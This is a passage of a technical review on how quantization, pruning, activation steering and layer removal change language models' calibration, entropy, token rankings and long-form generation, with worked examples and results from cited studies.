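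Quantization affects cloze and lettered scores very differently. Across 64 comparisons in small models, Abbas and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 between the accuracy changes under the two methods, although measurement noise would have allowed about 0.77. Much of this difference probably has causes other than altered confidence, such as a changed preference for the option listed first. The study did not isolate the contribution of confidence.

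### Neurons that act like a temperature setting

Some models contain individual MLP neurons that act almost exactly like temperature, which divides every logit by the same number. Temperature is therefore a relevant example, even though an intervention on a model's weights or activations is unlikely to scale the logits so uniformly. Earlier researchers had noticed these entropy neurons and suspected that they regulate confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they do it.

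The formula for the logits given earlier, *z* = *Wh* + *b*, leaves out how the model prepares *h*. Just before the output matrix, a normalization step rescales the hidden state to a standard size. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Suppose the state before this step is *s* + *n*, where the output matrix reads *s* normally but is almost blind to *n*, so that *Wn* is close to zero. If *s* and *n* are perpendicular, and we ignore the learned offset and the subtracted average, then

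$$z \;\propto\; \frac{W(s+n)}{\lVert s+n \rVert} \;\approx\; \frac{Ws}{\sqrt{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert n\rVert^2}}$$

Adding *n* barely affects any logit directly, but it makes the vector longer, so the normalization shrinks everything else. Every logit falls by the same factor, which is equivalent to a temperature of

$$T = \sqrt{1 + \lVert n\rVert^2/\lVert s\rVert^2}$$

Suppose an intervention adds a vector *n* to the final residual stream *s*, where *n* is perpendicular to *s* and has no direct effect on the logits. The final normalization then divides by a larger number, which shrinks the logits as a higher temperature would. If *n* is three-quarters as long as *s*, the temperature is 1.25, and token probabilities of (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) become about (0.45, 0.30, 0.17, 0.07). In GPT-2, the normalization also adds a learned bias after dividing. The bias's contribution to the logits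 doesn't shrink with the rest, so the token ranking is only approximately preserved.

GPT-2 Small has a hidden state with 768 dimensions, and its output matrix maps about a dozen directions in that space to nearly zero. Stolfo and colleagues found that the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. To test the mechanism, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) changed, once with the normalization free to adjust and once with its divisor held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed a large part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. Stolfo and colleagues also found similar neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B.

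These neurons seem to work as a hedge. One in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model's top token is right, and prevents very large losses when the model puts high probability on a wrong token. Its effect is strongest in repeated text, where the model predicts the next token with high confidence. When Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens twice and stopped this neuron from rising above its earlier average during the second copy, entropy fell by up to 70%.

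Researchers often estimate a neuron's effect by multiplying its output weights by the output matrix. For an entropy neuron, this gives nearly zero because the method ignores the normalization. The method also misses the effect of interventions that lengthen the hidden state in directions the output matrix maps to nearly zero. These interventions flatten the distribution, even if they appear to promote no token.

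### What happens without the normalization

If entropy neurons act through the normalization, removing it should stop them from working. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues removed the normalization from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number, one block at a time, and briefly retrained the model after each removal.

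In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of the top three entropy neurons with their averages cut the entropy of the output by more than 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, neither changed measurably. A control model that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorm showed a weaker effect than the original. This is good evidence that the neurons act through LayerNorm in GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-2 XL, however, removing the top three neurons shifted confidence in the opposite direction.

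The thirtyfold difference between the two percentages is not very surprising. If a model's probabilities match the actual frequencies of the next token, altering them raises the expected loss by the KL divergence, which is roughly proportional to the square of the change when the change is small. Entropy changes roughly in proportion to the change in temperature. For example, if the model's probabilities and the true frequencies are both (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 reduces entropy by 3.5% but raises the loss by only 0.2%. A nearly constant loss is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is unchanged. Stolfo and colleagues checked the ranking directly by counting how often the top token changed, and found few changes.

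Models without LayerNorm were also more confident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and a standard measure of miscalibration rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Disabling the entropy neurons can't be the whole explanation, because when Baroni and colleagues removed the top three neurons from their GPT-2 Small control, its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but its loss still differed by 2%.

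### Expected calibration error

The measure of miscalibration in that comparison is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an evaluator takes the model's confidence in each answer, usually the probability of its top option, and sorts the answers into bins, for example 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.8. Within each bin *b*, the evaluator compares average confidence with accuracy, and then averages the gaps:

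$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in the bin and *N* the total. Suppose a model gives the four options of every question probabilities of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), in some order, and its top option is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is zero. Changing the temperature changes the confidence but none of the answers:

| Temperature | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
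|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 70% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 70% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 70% | 0.23 |

The ECE is nearly the same in the first and last rows, although the model is overconfident in one and underconfident in the other, so the ECE alone does not show the direction of the miscalibration.

A low ECE also doesn't mean that the confidence is useful. In this example, the model has the same confidence in every answer, so its confidence can't be used to identify the 30% that are wrong. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC is in effect a rank-based metric for confidence because it depends only on the order of the answers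 by confidence, while the ECE depends on the confidence values themselves.

### Temperature scaling

If an intervention has only changed the effective temperature, an operator can reverse it with temperature scaling. This method finds the temperature that best fits the model's probabilities to the right answers on a set of labeled questions, then uses it for new ones. In the example, a model whose confidence is always 0.94 returns to exactly 0.70 with a fitted temperature of 2. Temperature scaling never changes which option comes first when it is applied to the options' final probabilities, but it can change which answer comes first when it is applied to each token of a longer answer, as the two-token example showed.

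Temperature scaling keeps the ranking of the options, so it can't correct an answer that quantization has flipped. Fitting confidence to the right answers may also take the model further from the original. Yang, Hou and colleagues tried an adaptive form of temperature scaling on quantized models, using six multiple-choice tests. Accuracy stayed at 68.3% and agreement with the original model's answers at 82.5%, because the ranking didn't change. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original rose from 0.032 to 0.045, and the average change in the margin between the top two options rose from 0.15 to 0.24. More flexible methods, which can reorder the options, raised accuracy to about 70% but lowered agreement to about 77–78%. A developer therefore has to choose between confidence that fits the right answers and confidence that matches the original model's.

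Those who want a quantized model to imitate the original can try to achieve this during quantization. GPTQ and similar methods use sample text, confusingly called "calibration data", to estimate which errors matter. Yang, Hou and colleagues built samples in which three-quarters of the text came from questions where the original model was close to a tie. They then tested whether a quantized model agreed with the original about which questions were answerable in SQuAD 2, a reading test that includes questions the passage cannot answer. Agreement was 85% with their sample, 83% with ordinary question-and-answer text not selected for near-ties, and 74% with Wikipedia text, so most of the gain over Wikipedia came from using question-and-answer text. On the six multiple-choice tests, several simpler samples did better than the near-tie one.

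### Conflicting results for quantized models

The same study compared six methods of 4-bit quantization on 72 model-dataset pairs, covering eight models and nine datasets. ECE was worse than the original model's in 58% to 67% of pairs, depending on the method, while accuracy was worse in 76% to 85%. If quantization had no consistent effect on calibration, ECE would get worse in about half the pairs, and the lower end of the range, 42 of 72, is not far from that.

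Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, found a clear deterioration at 4 bits. They simulated the simplest kind of rounding in two small Qwen3 models and asked each 1,200 multiple-choice questions with lettered options, in eight different orders:

| Model | Format | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16-bit | 0.676 | 49.4% | 0.182 |
| | 6-bit | 0.679 | 51.2% | 0.167 |
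| | 4-bit | 0.683 | 35.1% | 0.332 |
| 1.7B | 16-bit | 0.914 | 67.4% | 0.240 |
| | 6-bit | 0.926 | 68.3% | 0.242 |
| | 4-bit | 0.902 | 61.8% | 0.284 |

The ECE in every row equals average confidence minus accuracy, so we can separate the effects of the two. In the 0.6B model, ECE rose by 0.150 at 4 bits, of which 0.143 came from falling accuracy and only 0.007 from rising confidence. In the 1.7B model, confidence fell slightly. This is nearly the opposite of a rank-preserving change, because the answers changed while average confidence barely moved. Confidence also became less informative, with AUROC falling from 0.69 to 0.56 in the smaller model and from 0.78 to 0.75 in the larger.

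Much of the smaller model's calibration error came from a preference for the first-listed option, which it chose 78% of the time at 4 bits. When Khan and colleagues averaged its probabilities over four orders of the options, so that each option appeared once in each position, the ECE dropped from 0.332 to 0.087. Developers generally use better quantizers than this one, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

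Results for larger models are less alarming. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) tested five models of about 3 to 7 billion parameters at 8 and 4 bits, on five datasets. They used a variant of ECE that puts the same number of predictions in each bin. Quantization's effects on calibration were generally minor and varied in direction. Calibration stayed the same or got worse in two Qwen models, and tended to improve in Mistral-7B. Llama-2-7B improved consistently at 8 bits but had mixed results at 4. Phi-2 stayed the same or improved at 4 bits but was erratic at 8.

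Most of the 4-bit models were slightly less confident than the originals, but lower confidence need not affect calibration much if accuracy also falls. On a dataset of toxic comments, for instance, the 4-bit Llama-2-7B's confidence fell by 13% and its accuracy by 14%. Singh and Sajjad suggest that differences in how developers trained the models may explain the irregular pattern. It could also be due to chance, which later work tested for.

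### Response bias and chance

In November 2026, Abbas and colleagues measured how 8-bit and 4-bit quantization changed expected calibration error (ECE) in eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on five datasets, which gave 80 comparisons. Only 11 changes had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, and about four would be expected to by chance. Six of the 11 were improvements and five were losses. Because a nonsignificant result doesn't prove that ECE stayed the same, they also tested whether each change was small. In 68 of the 80 cases, they could rule out a change of more than 0.03 in either direction.

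The largest loss, an increase of 0.154, occurred with the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 on the yes-or-no test BoolQ. Its AUROC for telling "yes" questions from "no" questions stayed close to the chance level of 0.5, at 0.52 before quantization and 0.55 after. But quantization cut its share of "yes" answers from 58% to 19%, while the correct answer was "yes" in 62% of cases.

A shift in a model's overall preference for one answer can produce a large ECE even when no knowledge is lost. Suppose a model has no knowledge of the answers to a set of yes/no questions and gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 on every one. It always answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.6 and is right 62% of the time, so its ECE is 0.02. If an intervention lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.4 on every question, the model always answers "no", again with a confidence of 0.6, but is right only 38% of the time. Its ECE rises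 to 0.22.

To remove this effect, Abbas and colleagues added a constant to the "yes" score of every question, choosing its value on one half of the questions and applying it to the other half. The constant doesn't change how the questions within each half rank from least to most likely "yes". With this correction, the increase of 0.154 became a decrease of 0.031. The second-largest loss, 0.037 for Llama-3.2-1B, which did have some skill at the task, became a decrease of 0.008.

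These losses are real. Someone using the quantized SmolLM2 would get far more "no" answers, with misleading confidence. But the cause is a shift toward one answer, and describing the result as "worse calibration" hides both the cause and the easy correction. Reporting the share of each answer and the AUROC alongside the ECE would be useful. The study doesn't establish how often this shift happens in large models, which are less likely to be guessing.

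### Which questions the model is sure about

Quantization may shift the level of confidence and still leave the model surer of its right answers than its wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, put the same 3,000 trivia questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 16 bits and at about 5 bits, taking the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as its confidence. These are the AUROC values for each subject, along with the M-ratio, which adjusts a related measure for how well the model does on the questions:

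| Subject | AUROC, 16-bit | AUROC, 5-bit | M-ratio, 16-bit | M-ratio, 5-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 | 1.54 | 0.61 |
| History | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 | 1.44 | 1.35 |

The four subjects rank in the same order by AUROC in both formats, but arts goes from best to worst by M-ratio. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of zero between the two M-ratio columns, although the values in the table give −0.2, and attributes the change in order to the M-ratio's division by a measure of the model's skill. That measure was low and changed by different amounts in different subjects, which makes the ratio unstable.

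The recommendation to prefer AUROC is sensible, but the evidence for its stability is limited. It comes from one model and four subjects, and at 16 bits history and geography are only 0.004 apart. The model also sampled its answers at temperature 1, so some of the differences between formats may be variation between runs.

### Steering a model's stated confidence

Steering is a clearer example of confidence changing while the answers stay fixed. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two 3-billion-parameter models answer factual questions and then state their confidence from 0 to 99. Both models were badly overconfident. The researchers identified ten components in each model that raise the stated confidence. For each component, they computed a steering vector from the difference between prompts containing the model's own wrong answer and the same prompts with the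 correct answer substituted. They subtracted these vectors only while the model was stating its confidence, so its answers could not change.

They also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence (as a fraction) and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure facts, the results were:

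| Steering strength | Qwen2.5-3B: ECE | Brier | Llama-3.2-3B: ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.193 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

Moderate steering greatly reduced both errors, but stronger steering undid part of the gain. The gains were smaller on MMLU, where the best settings cut ECE by about a third in Qwen and by more than half in Llama.

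Llama's ECE was lowest at strength 0.6, but this may be less of an improvement than it appears, because its Brier score was already getting worse. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states a confidence of 20% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16, which is close to Llama's Brier score at that strength. Steering may therefore have made Llama state nearly the same confidence every time, at a level that happened to match its accuracy. Something similar may have happened to Qwen at strength 0.8, where its ECE and Brier score were both 0.170. A model that always states zero confidence has an ECE and a Brier score that both equal its accuracy.

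Zhao and colleagues studied the confidence a model states, which can differ from the probability it gives to its answer. Their steering was also aimed at confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether a vector for some other purpose, such as reducing sycophancy, would disturb calibration as a side effect.

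## Generated text after quantization and pruning

Most of the metrics described so far compare two models one token at a time, given the same preceding text. When each model generates a reply of hundreds of tokens, small differences can add up, and an early one can change the rest of the text.

### How KL adds up

A model's probability for a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities along the way. The log ratio of two models' probabilities for that text is therefore a sum with one term per token. Averaging this sum over texts sampled from the original model gives the chain rule for KL:

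$$\text{KL}(P_{1:T} \parallel Q_{1:T}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\text{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \parallel Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where *T* is the number of tokens and *x*₍<ₜ₎ is the prefix before token *t*. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) gives the general form, which also covers infinite divergences. The rule is exact, and it does not assume that tokens are independent, because each term already depends on the full prefix.

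An average KL divergence of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens. A typical text of that length sampled from the original model is about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) as likely under the original as under the altered model. Someone with access to both models' probabilities could usually tell which one wrote a given text. KL also accumulates when two models phrase equally good answers differently, so a large total doesn't mean that one model's text is better.

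Yao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCache*, measured how small per-token differences accumulate when a model's KV cache, the store of intermediate results it keeps for earlier tokens, is compressed. With the cache at a quarter of its size, the compressed model's log-probability for the original's output was lower by about 0.023 nats per token, or about 6 nats over 250 tokens. The corresponding figure of e⁻⁶, or 0.25%, is the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the same text, although the paper describes it as the probability that the compressed model reproduces the original's output. Any particular 250-token text is very unlikely under both models.

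The expectation in the chain rule is over prefixes sampled from the first distribution, which is the original model for the forward KL and the altered model for the reverse KL. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the reverse KL and points out that a change at one token also affects the later terms, because it changes which prefixes occur.

The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose the original model starts 99% of its replies with "So" and 1% with "Wait", while the altered model starts half of its replies with each. The two models agree exactly after "So", but after "Wait" their next-token distributions differ by 3 nats in either direction.

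| | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (original's prefixes) | 0.64 | 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Reverse KL (altered model's prefixes) | 1.61 | 0.50 × 3 = 1.50 | 3.11 |

The forward KL would barely increase even if the altered model looped endlessly after every "Wait". Multiplying the mean KL per token on Wikipedia passages by the length of a reply gives an even rougher estimate of the KL over the whole reply, because neither model wrote those passages.

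### When two greedy texts part

Under greedy decoding, the original and compressed models generate identical text until the first token flip. If each token had an independent 2% chance of flipping, the two texts would match for 100 tokens with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, and for 500 tokens with a probability of about 1 in 24,000.

Assuming independence gives only a rough estimate because some texts are much easier to reproduce than others. Helcig and colleagues fed their lightly quantized Qwen3-8B the original model's greedy replies to 15 prompts. The average flip rate was 1.9%, but a cookie recipe had one flip in 268 tokens, while an explanation of mRNA vaccines had 20 in 512. Suppose half of all prompts have a flip rate of 0.4% and half have 3.6%. The average is still 2%, but the chance of matching for 100 tokens is 67% for the first group and 3% for the second, or 35% overall. Such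 variation always makes long matches more common than the average flip rate implies.

Top-1 agreement was 98.1%, but each of the 15 replies contained at least one flip. If the quantized model had generated its own text greedily, none of its replies would have fully matched the original's.

The flips were spread about evenly over early and late positions, so Helcig and colleagues conclude that quantization errors do not compound in longer texts. Their test cannot establish that, because it used teacher forcing. The quantized model predicted each token from a fixed text rather than from its own earlier choices, so any damage those choices would cause later did not show up. Helcig and colleagues also describe all the flips as stylistic, but a replaced token starts a different continuation, and the test never generated those continuations.

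How much the first flip matters depends on the task, so a count of identical texts is a poor measure of quality. Du and colleagues ran uncompressed models in two 16-bit formats, and between 49% and 100% of the greedy outputs differed, depending on the model and the task. On a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote identical text in both formats only 26% of the time, but the two programs had the same test outcome in 98% of cases. On GSM8K, the arithmetic word problems, the same model's final answer changed between right and wrong on 19% of the questions.

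Metrics that give credit for partial overlap can instead understate the damage. With the smaller KV cache, Yao and colleagues' coding model kept more than 75% of its original score for word overlap with reference answers, but its share of correctly formatted code changes fell almost to zero. A tool call can fail because of one wrong delimiter, and the model's share of fully correct tool calls fell below 10% of the original level.

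In one long coding task, the compressed model wrote about 200 good lines before going wrong. Yao and colleagues attribute such failures to a bias that accumulates and drives the model away from text it can handle. Their KL measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not demonstrate it. Total KL divergence grew roughly linearly, but a constant error per token would produce the same growth on the original model's text even without feedback.

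### Hotter distributions and flipped tokens

Athmaram and colleagues examined how quantization interacts with the sampling settings. Most of their tests used Qwen3-4B, with its weights reduced to 3 bits by GPTQ. Quantization spread the probabilities out, so the 3-bit model at a temperature of 0.6 had the same average entropy as the original at 0.74. The increase in entropy came from tokens where the models were already uncertain, while the near-certain tokens that make up most of a text barely changed.

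When the researchers added random noise of the same size to the original model's logits, the entropy hardly changed, and if anything fell slightly. So disturbing the logits does not by itself explain this shift in entropy, although random noise was a good stand-in for quantization when Felicio related flips to KL.

They then divided the tokens by whether the original model's first choice was still first after quantization. It was still first at 83% of the positions they examined.

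| Requested temperature | Original's temperature with the same entropy | Forward KL, first choice kept | Forward KL, first choice flipped | Share of KL at flipped tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 12.66 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 7.01 | 81% |
| 1.0 | 1.26 | 0.31 | 3.55 | 70% |

These KL values are far higher than those in the llama.cpp results, partly because Athmaram and colleagues compared the distributions after top-p sampling with a cutoff of 0.95. They avoided infinite KLs by mixing a tiny uniform probability into both distributions, but a token that the cutoff removes from the quantized model's distribution still adds a large penalty, which depends on the amount mixed in. Turning off top-p for the quantized model cut its average KL at temperature 0.6 from 1.49 to 0.55. Even with top-p off and the temperature adjusted, the flipped tokens still accounted for about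 two-thirds of the KL.

The two groups of tokens need opposite corrections. Suppose the original gives three tokens probabilities of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). At one position, quantization flattens this to (0.69, 0.21, 0.10). At another with the same original probabilities, it promotes the second token and gives (0.10, 0.88, 0.02). Changing the quantized model's temperature has the following effects on the forward KL:

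| Quantized distribution | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice kept | 0 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| First choice flipped | 3.70 | 1.79 | 1.04 |

Cooling repairs the first distribution completely. In the second, cooling further lowers the probability of the token that should rank first. Warming raises it somewhat but never restores the order. If the original model's top token has rank *r* in the quantized model, no temperature or top-p setting can give it a probability above 1/*r*. In the 3-bit model, a displaced top token usually ranked second, which limited its probability to one-half.

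The simpler of the two forms of TempQuant, Athmaram and colleagues' method, looks for the single temperature and top-p cutoff that bring the quantized model closest to the original. It works like temperature scaling for calibration, but fits the original model's probabilities instead of the correct answers. For a requested temperature of 0.6, the best fit by forward KL was a temperature of 1.13 with top-p off. When fitted only to positions where quantization left the first-choice token unchanged, the best temperature was 0.63. Positions where it changed are a minority, but they account for enough of the divergence to determine the overall fit. By forward KL, raising the temperature therefore brought the quantized model closer to the original, even though its entropy was already too high.

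The temperature correction that brings the output closest to the original model depends on which divergence is used. Reverse KL gave a temperature of 0.15, a strong cooling, because it penalizes probability on tokens that the original would not choose. Jensen–Shannon divergence gave 0.67, close to the requested temperature.

### From 34% to 51% on MATH

The 3-bit model answered 200 competition problems from the MATH dataset once each, at a requested temperature of 0.6. Qwen's recommended sampling settings for its quantized models add a presence penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens the model has already used, and limit sampling to the 20 most likely tokens. TempQuant used a temperature of 1.01 with top-p off. These settings came from an earlier, coarser search whose KL was within 2% of the later search's.

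| Sampling settings | Accuracy | Accuracy with unfinished answers counted as wrong | Responses that hit the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 23.7% | 9.5% | 89.0% |
| Qwen's recipe | 33.8% | 26.0% | 67.0% |
| TempQuant | 51.0% | 36.7% | 47.5% |
| TempQuant with presence penalty | 53.5% | 46.7% | 29.0% |

All of these rows use the same weights. The usual grader takes the last answer in the text, so it can credit a response that reached the right answer but then continued until it hit the length limit. Counting such responses as wrong reduces TempQuant's lead over the recipe from 17 points to 11. The original model scores about 96% on MATH, so most of the loss remains even with the best settings. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, TempQuant raised accuracy from the recipe's 17.7% to 23.7%, which is still no better than guessing.

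### The role of repetition

Most of the 3-bit model's failures were loops. Across four reasoning tests at temperature 0.6, 84% of its responses ran to the length limit, compared with 3% of the original's, and most of those repeated the same text. Quantization worsens a weakness that reasoning models already have. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that every open reasoning model it tested loops at low temperatures and loops less as the temperature rises. Looping was more common in smaller models and on harder problems.

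A higher temperature can help a model leave a loop whether or not it brings the probabilities closer to the original model's. Athmaram and colleagues' results suggest that this effect accounts for most of TempQuant's gain. On the full MATH test, the 3-bit model scored 29.9% at a temperature of 0.6 and 50.4% at 1.0, with top-p left at 0.95 and no fitting. TempQuant scored 52.4% for a requested temperature of 0.6. For a requested temperature of 1.0, it scored 49.0%, slightly below the uncorrected model's 50.4%.

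The fitting is still useful for choosing the temperature. Finding a good setting by trial on MATH took about 7,800 graded responses, while TempQuant reached about the same accuracy with a few hundred ungraded ones. A fixed temperature of 1.0 would not suit every quantized model, because another 3-bit model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, collapses a little above that temperature.

Results across models, all for a requested temperature of 0.6, show how much depends on looping:

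| Model and format | MATH before | MATH after | Responses at the length limit, before and after | Forward KL removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 3-bit | 29.9% | 52.4% | 76.7%, 29.9% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B, 3-bit | 60.8% | 70.4% | 29.2%, 11.7% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 31B, 3-bit | 69.8% | 90.3% | 17.1%, 1.3% | 79% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 3-bit | 67.3% | 67.8% | 5.0%, 0.3% | 66% |
| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit (MXFP4) | 92.5% | 92.5% | 3.1%, 1.7% | 74% |
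| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit (AWQ) | 95.3% | 94.7% | 0.3%, 0.1% | 74% |

The shares at the length limit are averages over three or four tests. TempQuant removed between two-thirds and four-fifths of the forward KL in every model, but accuracy on MATH rose only in the three that often reached the length limit, so a large reduction in KL does not guarantee better answers. Quantization had lowered R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on MATH by 23 points, and TempQuant recovered almost none of that. The MXFP4 model's accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on the harder AIME problems, although it rarely reached the length limit, and TempQuant recovered only two points.

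Raising the temperature can do harm when the generated text has no loops to break. Athmaram and colleagues had models write eight short summaries of each of 128 news articles. At a temperature of 0.3, half of the original model's summaries were unique, compared with 72% of the 3-bit model's. A second form of TempQuant, which sets the temperature separately for every token, raised the 3-bit model's share to 99% when trained on forward KL. Training it on reverse KL, which favors lower temperatures, instead reduced the share to 63%, closer to the original's.

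An "oracle" tested the limit of such corrections. At every token, it looked up the original model's probabilities and chose the best temperature and cutoff for the quantized model. This isn't useful in practice because it requires running the original model too. On 64 MATH problems, the oracle reached 78%, compared with 53% for the single setting and 93% for the original, so even ideal settings for each token could not make up for the changed rankings.

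Quantization can change words that direct the rest of an answer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) compared a 3-bit model with its original on the same prefixes. KL divergence was highest where the quantized model chose words that express hesitation or open a new line of reasoning, and lowest where it was carrying out a calculation. Changing one of these hesitation or redirecting words can lead the model to check its work again.

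Adjusting the temperature did little to stop the 3-bit model from overusing words of doubt. Athmaram and colleagues sampled continuations at 14 points where their 3-bit model strongly favored "Wait" and the original did not, chosen because the effect was largest there. The original opened with a word of doubt 18% of the time, the 3-bit model 75%, and the 3-bit model with TempQuant 63%. Typical 4-bit quantization has little effect on length. Helcig and colleagues found that a uniform 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B used about 3% more reasoning tokens on GSM8K, with no loss of accuracy.

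### Choosing the right answer but not writing it

Pruning can damage written answers while leaving multiple-choice scores almost intact. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the pruned model has lost the answers or just no longer ranks them first. They used Wanda to remove half of Qwen3-8B's weights, then tested the pruned model on TyDiQA, a set of questions about short passages in many languages. They chose a multilingual test because the same pruning damages some languages much more than others. Written-answer accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

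The researchers tested the original and pruned models on each question by greedy open generation and by option scoring, which compared the right answer with three wrong ones. Among questions the original model got right both ways, the pruned model still chose the right option but failed to write it on 12% in English, 34% in Russian, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

For these questions, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 in the pruned model, out of a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. For questions the original model had already failed, the median was 17. Wen and colleagues describe the right answers as "demoted", though they were still close to the top.

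Other ways of decoding tell a similar story. These are the shares of 900 questions for which the right answer appeared:

| Method | Original | Pruned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 46.9% | 37.8% | −9.1 points |
| At least one of ten samples | 57.0% | 56.3% | −0.7 points |

Pruning may have affected the probabilities more than the second row suggests, because the ten-sample test detects the loss of an answer but can miss a large fall in its probability. If a model gives the right answer in half of its samples, at least one of ten will contain it 99.9% of the time. If pruning halves the model's rate of right answers to 25%, the chance of at least one in ten samples being right is still 94%. Picking out the right sample also requires an answer key, which a user doesn't have.

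Some of the demotion may come from a change of wording. In Wen and colleagues' main example, which asks when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century", which is less precise but consistent with the original answer. The grader marked the pruned model's answer wrong because it searches the response for the reference answer. A model that now starts its answers differently would also rank the expected first token a few places lower without having lost any knowledge.

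The effect of adding one worked example to the prompt supports the same conclusion. It cut the accuracy gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili, and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the example may have helped by making the expected style of answer clear. Under either explanation, the information survived pruning, but how much pruning would inconvenience a user depends on which explanation is correct.

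Demotion doesn't describe every model or language. Drawing ten samples recovered the right answer for 59% of the pruned model's greedy failures in Swahili but for only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. Qwen3 models smaller than 8 billion parameters lost at least about as much in option scoring as in writing, which looks more like a loss of knowledge. Model size alone doesn't explain this, because Phi-3-mini is also small, yet it could still choose but no longer write half of the answers it had previously both chosen and written correctly.

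### Removing whole layers

He and colleagues removed eight attention layers or eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B:

| Test | Original | Eight attention layers removed | Eight MLP layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| NQ-Open (short written answers) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K (written solutions) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| MBPP (programs) | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

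Their explanation is that the softmax amplifies small disturbances, multiple-choice tests use only a few tokens, and generation feeds errors back into the model.

The first part starts from an observation about cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point in the same direction. Removing one layer usually left the hidden state and the logits pointing almost the same way, but the probabilities changed much more. He and colleagues derive approximations for small logit changes Δ*z*:

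$$1 - \cos(z, z+\Delta z) \approx \frac{\lVert \Delta z_\perp \rVert^2}{2\lVert z \rVert^2}, \qquad 1 - \cos(p, q) \approx \frac{\text{Var}_r(\Delta z)}{2T^2}$$

where Δ*z*⊥ is the part of the change at right angles to *z*, and the variance weights each token by its squared probability. The first expression divides by the squared length of the entire logit vector, so a change can look small just because the logits are large. The second has no such divisor, and it depends mostly on the leading tokens.

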